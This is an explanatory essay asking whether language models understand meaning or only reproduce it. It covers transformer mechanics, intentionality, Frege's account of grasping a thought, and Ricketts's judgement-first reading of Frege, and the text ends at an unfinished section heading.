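# Do Language Models Understand or Only Reproduce Meaning? Intentionality, Judgement and Frege's Grasp of Thoughts

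## What is in dispute when people ask whether a language model understands?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, which can write fluent prose on almost any topic. Some philosophers, linguists and computer scientists hold that the models understand, at least in part, what they read and write. Others hold that the models only reproduce meaning. On this view, they follow patterns in what people have written to produce text that means something to readers, but they grasp none of that meaning themselves.

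The dispute predates language models. Descartes thought it inconceivable that a machine could arrange words so as to give a meaningful answer to whatever anyone said to it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey for the journal Philosophy Compass, opens with that passage because language models now seem to challenge it. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but produces fitting Chinese replies by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by rule is not enough for understanding. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which became the sceptics' best-known phrase.

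### How a model produces a sentence

Linguists have used the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" to test models. The software first splits it into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words or parts of words. We assume here that each of the five words is one token. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers, or vector, called the token's embedding. At this stage "cabinet" has the same vector whether the text is about furniture or a government.

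The network then revises the vectors, layer by layer, in the light of the surrounding text. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, which does this chiefly through a mechanism called attention. From each token's current vector the network computes three more, q, k and v, by multiplying it with matrices of learned numbers. To revise the vector at position i, it multiplies q at that position with k at each position j up to i, and turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1:

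a(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

The token at position i then receives the sum of all the v vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Working models also divide the scores by a constant before computing the weights. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that an attention unit can become sensitive to syntactic or semantic relations between words because training can adjust the matrices. When a unit gives "keys" a high weight at the position of "cabinet", that position receives the information that the subject is plural, which the next word depends on. Each layer runs many such units in parallel and then passes every vector through another small network.

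After the last layer, the model uses the final vector at "cabinet" to score every token in the vocabulary. The same exponential formula converts the scores into a probability for each possible next token, given all the tokens before it: P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their scores, so if "are" scores 3 points above "is", it is e³, or about 20, times as probable. A system that matched the verb to the nearest noun would favour "is", since "cabinet" is singular. Millière and Buckner report a large body of experiments in which modern models follow the grammatical structure instead. The software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the whole computation again on the longer text, here "The keys to the cabinet are".

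The numbers in the embeddings and matrices come from training. In pretraining, the long first stage, developers run the network on text from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words. At each position a loss function measures how badly the model predicted the next token, typically as −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If that token is "are" and the model gave it a probability of 0.4, the loss is 0.92. If the model gave it 0.04, the loss is 3.22. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts all the numbers slightly to lower the loss. Nobody enters a rule of subject–verb agreement or a fact about cabinets. The text carries no annotations, so the model can learn only from which tokens occur with which others.

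The hypothesis that this could yield anything like meaning comes from the linguistics of the 1950s, when John Firth and Zellig Harris proposed that a word's distribution across texts can represent its meaning. In early versions, one number in the vector for "dog" recorded how often "dog" occurred near "bark". Grindrod places transformers in the same tradition because they modify word vectors according to context and represent that context only by distribution.

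Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may go on with more questions, as an exam paper would. To make a chat model, developers train it further on sample prompts with good responses, then use people's rankings of its answers to adjust it towards answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. In a further stage, developers train the most advanced models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Each step joins the text that the model processes next, which lets it solve serial problems that a single pass through the network cannot. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into one index of capability. On this index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first of these reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points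 a year for models without that training. The comparison is not controlled, and developers have probably put more effort into the reasoning models in other ways too. The written steps also do not establish how the model arrived at its answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of the steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is correct.

Many products also surround the model with ordinary program code that assembles its prompts, calls tools such as web browsers and feeds the results back. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness and defines an agentic language model as the model plus its harness. A person who asks whether "it" understands may therefore mean the network or the larger system, and the system may have a capacity that the network lacks, such as looking something up.

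### Why the training method does not settle the matter

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common inference that language models cannot reason or understand because they only predict the next word. Developers also train models on other goals in later stages, and the goal a system was trained on does not fully describe what the system does. To predict "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", a network may have to keep track of which noun is the subject, and only a study of the trained network can show whether it does. This rebuts a quick argument against understanding but provides no argument that models do understand.

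Reproduction need not mean copying. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that converses by looking up each remark in a giant table of every possible exchange. Language models differ from Blockhead because, although they memorise some passages word for word, they also produce sentences that occur nowhere in their training text. A more careful sceptic accepts this but says that the models interpolate, meaning that they do well on tasks close enough to their training examples and fail unpredictably beyond them. The sceptical claim that needs an answer is that a system could produce new and even correct sentences by following patterns, with no grasp of what any of them means.

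Sceptics and their opponents disagree about how to describe capable systems whose test results both sides mostly accept. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives the company's own figure of 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. An OpenAI model found 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Models of the same generation still produce confident false statements. The leading score on one test of factual recall was 54 on a scale from −100 to +100, achieved by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

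### Aboutness, original and derived

Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality. *Intentionality* (Speaks 2007) gives everyday examples: the name "Saul Kripke" is about Saul Kripke, a belief about the dreary weather in South Bend is about that city, a blue stripe on a map is about the St. Joseph River, and the needle of a fuel gauge is about the petrol in the tank. The term has no special connection to intentions in the everyday sense. An intention to finish an article has intentionality because it is about finishing the article, and so do beliefs, hopes and fears about it. The similarity of the two words causes confusion in the debate over language models, where some philosophers argue that a word cannot refer unless its user has certain intentions. That is a substantive claim and does not follow from the definition of intentionality.

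Anything with intentionality has content, meaning that it represents something as being so. Content differs from reference, which is the thing an expression stands for. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are true of the same animals, but they differ in content because having a heart is not the same as having a kidney. "Zeus", on the usual view, has content but refers to nothing. The German logician Gottlob Frege drew the classic version of this distinction, between an expression's reference and its sense, the way the expression presents what it refers to.

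A map is about a river because people drew it and read it that way. This borrowed aboutness is called derived intentionality. A state has original intentionality if it is about something by itself, and human thoughts are the usual example. Franz Brentano wrote in 1874 that every mental phenomenon, and nothing else, is directed at an object. Maps and fuel gauges look like counterexamples, but a follower of Brentano can answer that only minds have original intentionality. According to the standard reply in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sentences in a book are about things only through the states of mind of the author and the readers. Many philosophers also think language gets its meaning from thought, for instance from what speakers intend to convey, although Speaks notes that agreement on this is far from universal.

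If a language model's text works like a printed map, a chatbot's sentence can be about Paris even if nothing in the machine is about anything. Someone who calls the output meaningful may be claiming only that, and someone who calls it meaningless may be denying only that it has original intentionality. The two can therefore contradict each other in words without disagreeing, although some people reject even the modest claim that the sentence is about Paris.

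### Four questions under one word

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (June 2026) describes the usual debate between critics who think that a model handles only empty form and others who suspect that it has something like human understanding. We seem forced to choose between these views because the word "understand" covers several separate questions.

- Does the text that a model produces have meaning, beyond looking like text that does?
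- Do the words in it refer, so that "Paris" stands for the city?
- Does the model have internal states with content, states that represent something and could get it wrong?
- Does the model understand what it reads and writes?

Grindrod recalls Hilary Putnam's example of an ant that crawls across a beach and happens to trace the exact shape of "Nero played while Rome burned". The ant has not used a sentence. Meaning requires something more than the right shapes, and the question is whether a language model supplies it or only produces the right shapes. Much of the dispute is between rival metasemantic theories, which are theories of what makes an expression or a state mean what it means.

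Reference needs separate treatment from meaning because a sentence can be meaningful even if a name in it refers to nobody, as in "Zeus is angry". Showing that a model's sentences have meaning therefore doesn't show that its words refer to anything.

Internal content is content in the network's activity, regardless of what happens to its output. When a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", some pattern of numbers inside it may represent the subject as plural. That would be content about words, and a model might well have it without having any state that is about physical keys.

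Understanding is the vaguest of the four, since people mean different things by the word. It may require beliefs, consciousness, or the ability to use what one has read. For Frege, it would begin with grasping a thought, which is the sense of a complete sentence. Understanding may also come in degrees. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes three varieties, arranged in a hierarchy. On a scheme like this, a simple yes or no to whether language models understand would be rather uninformative.

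Some philosophers answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. Grindrod (2023), in an essay for World Philosophy Day, largely assumes that ChatGPT is not conscious, has no beliefs or intentions and does not understand what it writes, yet he defends the idea that it uses words meaningfully. He says that he can talk about molybdenum without knowing what its essential feature is, plausibly because he belongs to a linguistic community whose chemists do know. Perhaps a language model uses all its words the way he uses "molybdenum". Since Grindrod already grants that ChatGPT has no mind, anyone who rejects this suggestion has to dispute the inference from belonging to a linguistic community to using words meaningfully.

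### The main positions

Millière and Buckner's survey is useful, though they describe it as opinionated and Millière takes a side in one of the disputes it covers. On the meaning of the output, sceptics such as Emily Bender and Alexander Koller hold that a system that learns only from text never connects words with things, and so cannot learn what the words mean. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that meaning depends on intentions, at least implicit ones, which a language model cannot have. Externalists reply that a name refers through a chain of uses leading back to its bearer, and that a model may join the chain through its training text. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald class the models among cultural technologies, whose output inherits its meaning from what people wrote. Conceptual-role theorists look for meaning in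 the links between concepts, which are abundant in text. Some fictionalists hold that the output is strictly meaningless, but that readers benefit from pretending it has meaning.

People also disagree about the model's inner life, and this disagreement cuts across these camps. Representationalists such as Millière argue that training can give a network's internal states the function of tracking facts about the world. Interpretationists hold that a model has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it best explains what it does, so they don't need to examine its internal states. Beckmann and Queloz contend that findings about how trained networks work, when interpreted using a theory of understanding, make it hard to maintain that models merely imitate. Biological naturalists tie consciousness to the chemistry of living bodies, while many other philosophers think current models lack it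 because of limitations that engineers could one day remove.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as evidence. A philosopher who thinks that reference requires an intention, and that no program of this type could form one, can answer the question from the model's design alone. A philosopher who thinks that a state's content depends on what training selected it to do also needs experiments on the trained network.

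## What did Frege mean by grasping a thought?

Gottlob Frege (1848–1925) came to the philosophy of language from mathematics. He wanted to know whether the truths of arithmetic follow from logic alone, and he invented a notation because everyday language was too imprecise for the proofs he needed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege*, language was probably never his main interest. He studied sentences because people depend on them for access to thoughts, his term for what sentences express. He used the word *fassen* (to grasp) for the relation between a thinker and a thought. For Frege, a thought is a kind of sense, so his account of grasping depends on his distinction between sense and reference.

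### Sense, reference and thought

In notes from 1906, translated in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, Frege compares the sentences "The Evening Star is the same as the Evening Star" and "The Morning Star ...". They differ in only one name, and both names refer to the planet Venus. If a name contributed only its reference to a sentence, the two sentences would express the same thing. But anyone can know the first without looking at the sky, while the second took astronomy to establish. Frege concludes that each name also has a sense, a way of presenting the planet, and that the two names differ in sense.

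Frege illustrated the distinction between reference, sense and idea with a telescope pointed at the moon. The moon corresponds to the reference. The image the lens projects inside the telescope corresponds to the sense, because it shows the moon from one standpoint but several observers can use it. The image on an observer's retina, which belongs to that observer alone, corresponds to what Frege calls an idea.

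The sense of a sentence is a thought, and the senses of its words are parts of that thought. The things the words stand for are not parts of it, so Mont Blanc itself is not part of the thought that Mont Blanc is more than 4,000 metres high. Frege described himself as starting from truth rather than from these parts, then introducing a thought as anything to which the question "Is it true?" applies, and only afterwards analysing thoughts into their parts.

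Frege (1918) reaches this definition in "The Thought" (*Der Gedanke. Eine logische Untersuchung*) by considering what sort of thing can be true. People call pictures, ideas, sentences and thoughts true. But a picture, considered only as a visible object, is no more true than a stone or a leaf. It can be true only if someone intends it to represent something, and a viewer who doesn't know that a picture is supposed to show Cologne Cathedral doesn't know what to compare it with. A viewer who does know, and asks whether the picture is true, is asking whether the sentence "The picture agrees with the cathedral" is true. A sentence without a sense is only a series of sounds, so when we call a sentence true we mean that its sense is true.

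Not every sentence expresses a thought. Commands, wishes and requests have a sense, but they are neither true nor false. Frege also excludes groans, sighs and laughter that vent feelings, unless people have specially agreed to use them as messages. Sentences also convey much that isn't part of the thought they express. The choice among the German words for a horse, *Pferd*, *Ross*, *Gaul* and *Mähre*, matters greatly to a poet but makes no difference to the thought. "Alfred has not come yet" suggests that someone expects Alfred, but the sentence isn't false if nobody does. The words alone don't always determine the thought. A reader who finds "I was here today" on a scrap of paper needs to know who wrote it, where and when, to tell which thought it expresses.

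### A test for difference of thoughts

In a 1906 survey of his doctrines, Frege treats two sentences as expressing the same thought if anyone who recognises the content of one as true must immediately recognise the content of the other as true. So two sentences express different thoughts if someone who understands both can accept one and reject the other. *Frege's theory of sense* gives a broader modern version, on which two sentences differ in "cognitive significance" if a rational agent who understands both can take an attitude of any kind towards one without taking it towards the other.

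The two star sentences express different thoughts by this test, because a person can understand both names and still deny that the morning star is the evening star.

In "The Thought," Frege imagines that Dr Gustav Lauben says, "I have been wounded." Leo Peter hears him and reports some days later, "Dr Gustav Lauben has been wounded." Rudolf Lingens heard the doctor's remark and now hears Peter's report. Both Peter and Lingens understand the name to mean the only doctor living in a certain house. But Lingens does not know Dr Lauben personally and does not realise that the wounded speaker was that doctor. He therefore cannot know that the two remarks concern the same matter, and he could believe one and doubt the other. Frege concludes that Peter has not expressed the thought that Dr Lauben expressed, although both spoke about the same man and the same wound.

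The word "straightaway" matters because a student may understand two provably equivalent theorems, yet accept one and doubt the other until she has seen the proof. By Frege's test, the theorems express different thoughts. The test is less reliable for showing that two sentences express the same thought. Anyone who understands "5 = 5" and "7 = 7" accepts both immediately, but it would be odd to say that they express the same thought.

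The test also presupposes understanding, so it cannot detect it. If a parrot could answer "yes" to one star sentence and "no" to the other, we would learn nothing from its answers about what the sentences express. A language model's different responses to the sentences would be evidence about thoughts only if we already had reason to believe that the model understood the sentences.

### Why thoughts are not ideas

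Frege used the word "idea" (*Vorstellung*) for almost everything in a person's inner life, including sense impressions, products of the imagination, feelings, moods and wishes. He did not count thoughts as ideas, and "The Thought" contains his main case for excluding them, which he builds from everyday scenes. In one, he goes for a walk with a companion and they both see a green field. Each has his own visual impression of the green, but he sees the field and not the impression, and neither can compare his impression with the other's. Frege then picks up a strawberry and holds it between his fingers. His companion sees the same strawberry but cannot have Frege's impression of it.

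Rousse (2015), in *Demythologizing the Third Realm*, points out that Frege gives himself a companion in these examples because he is interested in agreement and contradiction. Suppose one walker says the strawberry is ripe and the other says it isn't. If their thoughts were ideas, each man would be describing a private state, and both descriptions could be correct, just as one person's impression of blue does not contradict another's impression of green. But the walkers do contradict each other, so there must be one thought that the first accepts and the second rejects.

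Frege argued in 1897 that processes in the brain are not thoughts because, like eddies in a river, they are neither true nor false and cannot contradict one another. Even if the dance of atoms in his brain were a thousand times livelier than the dance of gnats on a summer evening, he wrote, it would be absurd to call it true. By the same argument, the changing numbers inside a language model are not thoughts. This does not count against machines in particular, since the argument applies equally to neurons. For both brains and models, the question is whether the process amounts to grasping a thought.

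Thoughts are not physical things either. We say we see that the sun has risen, but the thought that it has risen does not send out rays that reach the eye, as the sun does. Frege concluded that "a third realm must be recognized" beside the outer world and the world of ideas, a conclusion that Epoché Magazine's *Why Thoughts Are Not In The Head* (2019) takes as its motto. Like physical bodies, thoughts are independent of any particular mind, and like ideas, they have no location. They are also timeless, or at least unchangeable. Platonist readers take this realm literally, while deflationary readers treat Frege's talk of it as another way of describing how people make and dispute claims.

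### Grasping without judging

Frege separates three acts that people don't distinguish in ordinary speech. He calls grasping a thought "thinking", acknowledging that the thought is true "judging", and making that judgement known "asserting".

A yes/no question shows that someone can grasp a thought without judging it to be true. Someone who asks "Has the sun risen?" must already grasp the thought that the sun has risen, or she would not know what she was asking. But she has not judged it to be true, since that is what she wants to find out. Frege says that the question and the statement "The sun has risen" contain the same thought, to which the statement adds an assertion and the question adds a request. Replying "yes" is enough to assert that thought because the question already contains all of it. Someone who replies "no" must also grasp the thought to reject it.

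Frege treats questions that begin with "who" or "when" differently. He regards "Who discovered Neptune?" as an incomplete sentence for the hearer to complete, so it doesn't yet express a thought that could be true.

Scientific work often follows the order of Frege's three acts. A researcher first grasps a thought, which she could express as a question, and recognises it as true only after an investigation that may take years. Until then, she thinks the thought without holding it true. Grasping a thought therefore demands less than believing it. As far as this distinction goes, a being that never formed a belief could still grasp many thoughts.

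The word "true" does not turn a thought into a judgement. "It is true that I smell the scent of violets" has the same content as "I smell the scent of violets". Frege locates the force of an assertion in the form of the statement, but a speaker who uses that form without being serious, such as an actor on stage, asserts nothing.

### How can a mind reach something timeless?

Grasping a thought is an event that occurs in one person's mind at a particular time. A student who fails to follow a theorem on Monday may grasp it on Tuesday. The thought she grasps belongs to no one and did not begin when she grasped it. Frege's account thus requires a private process in time to connect with something that is neither private nor in time.

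Frege sometimes tried to set aside the question of how we grasp thoughts. In a manuscript on logic from 1897, he says that for a logician's purposes it is enough that people can grasp thoughts and take them to be true, however they do it. But in the same paragraph he admits that psychology alone cannot explain how, since the mental process reaches something that is not mental. He calls the process "perhaps the most mysterious of all" and says the question is "still far from being grasped in all its difficulty".

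Frege had reason to return to grasping in "The Thought", where he says that something with no effect on anything would be unreal as far as we are concerned. Thoughts have effects only because people grasp them, take them to be true and act accordingly. If nobody could grasp thoughts, Frege could hardly claim that science discovers them. Rousse infers that, for Frege, a failure to explain grasping would put the reality of human knowledge in doubt.

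Frege's metaphor of "grasping" a thought conveys that thoughts do not depend on being thought, but leaves open what it is to think one. In 1897 he wrote that words such as "grasp", "seize" and "conceive" give "essentially the right perspective", because what a person takes hold of is there before she takes hold of it. A thinker does not create the thought, just as a hand does not create the stone it holds. In a footnote to "The Thought", he calls the expression metaphorical and says that "content of consciousness" is no less so. A stone in someone's hand is the content of the hand in a different and more external way than the bones and muscles are.

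### The "non-sensible something"

Frege comes closest to an answer near the end of "The Thought", where he argues against the view that sense impressions are our only source of knowledge and that thoughts are a kind of idea. When two people look at a tree, their retinal images differ, and so their visual impressions are markedly different. Yet both see the tree in the same place. Frege infers that visual impressions are necessary for seeing things but not sufficient. What has to be added, he writes, "is not anything sensible", and without this "non-sensible something" each of us would be confined to an inner world. He then suggests that something non-sensible could perhaps also enable us to grasp thoughts, even without sense impressions.

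Frege does not identify this something, and his readers disagree about what it could be. According to Rousse, Michael Dummett took it to be a thought or something like one. This fits Frege's view of perception well, since seeing that a flower has five petals involves thinking and judging as well as having a visual experience. If what the impressions lack is a thought, we can understand how two people with different impressions see the same fact. But this something is also supposed to enable us to grasp thoughts, and Wolfgang Malzkorn objected that the explanation is circular, since it has us grasp thoughts by grasping a thought.

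A defender of Dummett could respond that Frege had two different non-sensible things in mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy in effect does this when it identifies the missing element in perception with the thought itself, and then proposes that reason, or what Frege calls "the power of thinking", enables people to grasp thoughts. Rousse finds it implausible to posit more than one non-sensible thing. Frege's wording seems to permit it, though, because he says only that something non-sensible could "also" lead us to thoughts, not that it would be the same thing. Even so, this response uses the thought to explain perception, and the defender still has to explain grasping.

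Malzkorn himself proposed that the non-sensible something is a faculty that turns sense impressions into perceptions, and that Frege explained grasping elsewhere. He relied on a passage in which Frege says that a thinker owns her thinking but not the thought, yet something in her consciousness must be "aimed at the thought". Frege compares the thought to the star Algol, which is different from anyone's idea of it. On Malzkorn's reading, what is aimed at the thought is an idea, and a private mind grasps a public thought by having an idea with that thought as its content.

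Rousse objects that Frege mentions retinal images to show how private impressions are, and has no interest in how the mind processes them. Malzkorn also used the footnote about the hand to argue that a thought is, in a weak sense, a content of the mind, but Rousse reads the footnote only as a warning about metaphors.

The more serious difficulty is that Malzkorn never says what an idea of a thought is. Rousse uses the sentence "Lieutenant John Pike shot pepper spray into the faces of protesting students". Someone who grasps this thought may feel anger, or may picture a man walking along a row of seated students with a can of orange spray. The anger cannot carry the information that Pike sprayed the students. The picture seems more promising, but Frege's account doesn't explain how it could carry that information either. Frege's remarks on Cologne Cathedral strengthen the objection. If a painted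 picture is not true or false until someone intends it to represent something, a mental picture presumably needs something similar, which would then play the role that Malzkorn assigned to the idea.

Rousse proposes instead that the non-sensible something is the capacity to use and understand language. Words themselves are sensible, since we hear and see them, and the capacity works on them. To understand a statement or question that one hears is to grasp the thought it expresses. People show this capacity when they tell an assertion from a sigh of pain, or recognise the same claim in different words. On this view grasping is an act, and need not be analysed as a link between a mind and a separate entity. Dummett disliked explanations in terms of a capacity because he thought they called realism about thoughts into question, a result that Rousse welcomes.

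### Rousse's account applied to "5 + 7 = 12"

Arithmetic is a good test because nobody has a sense impression of the number 12. Rousse says that when a person thinks that 5 + 7 = 12, she is aware of a mental image of the sentence, in written marks or in sounds. Her thinking is aimed at the thought because the sentence expresses it. He thus accepts a modified form of Malzkorn's claim, in which the idea that plays a part in grasping a thought is an idea of a sentence.

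A child who has memorised the line "5 + 7 = 12" and can picture it perfectly, but has no idea what the plus sign means, has the image without grasping the thought. A German speaker who silently says "fünf plus sieben ist zwölf" has a different image and does grasp the thought. Rousse's account covers both cases, because the image of the sentence contributes nothing unless the thinker can also understand the sentence.

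It is harder to say what this understanding consists of. Rousse most stresses the ability to tell assertions from expressions of feeling, but this is too general to explain how someone grasps a particular thought. Someone with this ability knows that other people can contradict "5 + 7 = 12" but not a groan. But people can also contradict "5 + 6 = 11", and grasping one of these thoughts is not the same as grasping the other. The difference must lie in some more specific competence, such as being able to add, or seeing that 12 − 7 = 5 follows from the first equation. Rousse does not describe this competence. And if understanding a sentence just is grasping its thought, then explaining grasping as the capacity to understand sentences comes close to the circularity that Malzkorn found in Dummett.

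Rousse could reply that the circle is a problem only for someone who still has to explain how the mind reaches a timeless object. Without that to explain, the remaining task is to describe what competent speakers can do. That seems more manageable than the question Frege found so mysterious, but the answer matters a great deal for a machine. A pocket calculator displays the right sum without understanding it, so the competence in question must involve more than giving correct answers.

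Frege's writings support Rousse's emphasis on language up to a point. In 1882 Frege compared the importance of symbols for thought with the discovery of how to sail against the wind. He thought sense impressions are so vivid that each new one drives out the memory images left by the last. A symbol gives a person's attention a fixed point to return to, so that she can think about what is absent or invisible. Applying one symbol to many similar things also leads her to think about what they have in common, which is a concept. Frege saw that people could hardly have invented language without already having some ability to reason, and answered that reason and language advance each other by turns, much as physics and its instruments do.

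These arguments are about creatures whose senses dominate their attention. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the arguments do not show that thoughts themselves depend on language.

One of Rousse's main quotations is also weaker in the original German. In the translation he uses, Frege says that a thought is clothed in a sentence, which the senses can perceive, "and thereby we are able to grasp it". Frege's word is *fassbarer*, "more graspable", which implies only that the sentence makes the thought easier to grasp.

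An essay Frege wrote shortly before his death raises a further problem for Rousse. Rousse quotes its claim that human beings can be conscious of a thought only in connection with some sentence or other. But Frege goes on to say that this necessity lies in our own nature, not in that of the thought. He sees no contradiction in supposing that there are beings who grasp the same thoughts as we do without putting them into perceptible form. Rousse says that the capacity he means is not tied to the grammar of natural languages, and he counts mathematical notation as language. But the beings Frege imagines would need no symbols at all, so whatever enables them to grasp thoughts cannot be a capacity for language.

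The late essay fits a more modest view, on which people have a power of thinking that they can use only through sentences or other symbols. Language then explains how people hold on to thoughts and share them, but not what makes their use of a sentence thinking. Frege named this power without analysing it. On this view, however many sentences a language model produces, they do not show whether it has this power too.

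## Why does Ricketts start from judgement?

At the beginning of *The Foundations of Arithmetic*, Frege tells his readers always to separate the psychological from the logical and the subjective from the objective. Many take this to distinguish two kinds of thing. Pains and mental images exist only in someone's mind, while planets, numbers and thoughts exist whether or not anyone thinks about them. On this platonist reading, the independent existence of things explains how our statements can be definitely true or false, regardless of our ability to make or understand them.

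In *Objectivity and objecthood*, the Frege scholar Thomas Ricketts (1986) rejects this reading. He argues that Frege starts from what people do when they make and dispute claims, and that we should understand Frege's talk of independent things in terms of that activity. If Ricketts is right, grasping a thought means having an ability, which a person shows by judging, contradicting and inferring, rather than making contact with a timeless object.

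### Asserting and venting

According to Ricketts, Frege's distinction between objective and subjective "lodges in the contrast between asserting something and giving vent to a feeling". In his example, one person sighs with contentment and another groans because he is uncomfortably full. Their feelings are opposite, but the sigh does not contradict the groan, and neither person has made a mistake. If one of them then says the last train has gone and the other says it hasn't, they contradict each other, and one of them is wrong.

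People can also make assertions about their feelings. If the man who groaned says "I feel ill", he makes a claim about himself. A friend who suspects him of wanting to leave early could deny that claim, but couldn't deny the groan. So the contrast depends on what someone does with an utterance, not on its topic.

Ricketts treats the third realm as Frege's means of "systematically redescribing selected features of our linguistic practices". Rousse, who accepts this deflationary reading, says these features include how people share and dispute claims, and their ability to recognise the same claim in different words, which is why Frege advised aspiring logicians to study foreign languages. When Frege says that a thought has no owner, a deflationary reader can take him to mean that anyone may accept or dispute a claim, whoever made it first. On the same reading, his statement that a thought is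 true even if nobody thinks it means that a claim can be correct before anyone has made it.

### Judgement before thoughts

Ricketts objects mainly to the platonist reading's order of explanation, on which we understand what an independently existing thing is before we understand judgement, assertion, inference and truth. Ricketts reverses this order. Suppose Ann says a bridge is safe and Ben says it isn't. We can see that they contradict each other without a theory of thoughts, and we can then introduce "the thought" as what Ann accepts and Ben rejects. We could introduce the notion of an object similarly. We may infer from "5 is prime" that something is prime, and such inferences show that "5" works as a name. To say that 5 is an object is to say that "5" has this role in true statements.

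Frege's argument that nobody can define truth gives Ricketts some support. Suppose that truth is correspondence with reality, and write C(p) for the claim that the thought p corresponds with reality. Ricketts points out that someone who asserts things with complete disregard for whether they are correct is only play-acting or mouthing words. To judge that Socrates is mortal, a person must therefore take her judgement to meet the standard of correctness. If the definition states that standard, she must already have judged that C(p). But this is another judgement, and it has to meet the same standard, so she needs a whole series:

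p, C(p), C(C(p)), …

She could never make her first judgement. Frege's own view avoids the regress because, for him, "it is true that" adds nothing to a thought, so there is no second thing to judge. On Ricketts's interpretation, anyone who judges already has a regard for truth, and we cannot first say what truth is and then explain judging as applying that standard.

Ricketts later admitted that the assumption behind the regress would sound "gratuitous" to many people today. A defender of correspondence can say that truth consists in correspondence even if people who judge never think about it, just as people can drink water without thinking about hydrogen. *Frege, the self-consciousness of judgement, and the indefinability of truth* (2021) considers this kind of objection and notes that, for Frege, a definition must have the same sense as the word it defines. If "true" were defined as correspondence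 in this way, anyone who took a thought to be true would also take it to correspond with reality. So the regress is a good argument against defining truth in Frege's strict sense, but it leaves open what truth consists in.

### Can anyone judge something false?

In *Logic and Truth in Frege* (Ricketts and Levine, 1996), Ricketts takes Frege's description of judgement as acknowledging a truth at face value. He writes that, for Frege, to make a judgement is to acquire a piece of knowledge. It seems to follow that nobody can judge falsely, because a false thought cannot be acknowledged as a truth.

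Frege's own use of the judgement stroke, the sign he put in front of a sentence in his logical notation to assert it, includes an awkward case. In 1893 he put the stroke in front of Basic Law V, an axiom of the system from which he hoped to derive arithmetic. Bertrand Russell later wrote to him about a contradiction that follows from the law. Van der Schaar (2018) points out in *Frege on Judgement and the Judging Agent* that Frege left out the stroke when he presented the law again in an afterword of October 1902. It would be natural to say that he had judged the law to be true and was mistaken.

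Ricketts's point is that Frege would not use the word "judgement" for a mistake of this kind, not that people are infallible. Frege tends to write *Urteil* (judgement) where the thought is true, and *Fürwahrhalten* (holding true) elsewhere. He also insisted that nothing follows from false premises, and in a letter of 1917 he called reasoning from them a pseudo-inference. But in an early manuscript on logic, he says plainly that we can make mistakes. Michael Dummett thought it absurd to attribute to Frege the view that judgements are never false. Michael Kremer argues that in the philosophical German of the time, *anerkennen*, the verb translated as "acknowledge" or "recognise", could mean no more than "hold true".

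Mark Textor accepts that only truths can be judged and explains errors as failed attempts at judgement. He compares acknowledging the truth of a thought with acknowledging an object, as a mathematician may acknowledge numbers that are not real numbers. On this account, judgement relates a thinker, a thought and a truth-value, and the thinker cannot acknowledge a truth-value that the thought doesn't have. Van der Schaar objects that Frege never speaks of pseudo-judgements, although he does speak of pseudo-inferences. She adds that we describe a relation with a predicate, as in "John judges that snow is white", whereas someone who writes the judgement stroke thereby makes an assertion and does not describe anyone.

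Shieh (2021), in *What could be the Great Debt to Frege?*, distinguishes judging, an activity, from judgement, the achievement it aims at. To make the judgement that 5 is prime is to recognise that 5 falls under the concept of being prime. Judging requires aiming at such recognition, but the attempt can fail even when the person thinks it has succeeded. On this account, Frege was judging when he wrote down Basic Law V, but he did not make a judgement. This sounds paradoxical only because English uses "judgement" for both the attempt and the success.

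Others locate the link between judgement and knowledge in the judging person's own point of view. *Frege, the self-consciousness of judgement, and the indefinability of truth* compares judging with reading aloud. Someone reading aloud understands herself to be reading what is there, and this understanding is part of reading rather than a separate thought about it. She may still misread a word. Similarly, someone who judges understands herself to be recognising a truth, although an observer may see that she is wrong. Van der Schaar offers a similar solution and illustrates it with Moore's paradox. "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. A speaker can sensibly assert "It's raining, but John doesn't believe it", because she is describing someone else's belief from outside.

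The 2021 article also finds evidence for this reading in how Frege defends his claim that no one can infer from a falsehood. He considers the objection that people can reason from a mere hypothesis. If his claim were about what people can do, a more obvious objection would be that they can reason from false beliefs. He ignores that objection, which makes sense if he is describing inference as it is for the person inferring, who takes her premises to be true. This reading explains the texts better than Textor's does, but it also requires more of a thinker. On Shieh's view she must aim at the truth, while on the self-consciousness view she must also understand herself to be getting it right.

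### The case for taking Frege literally

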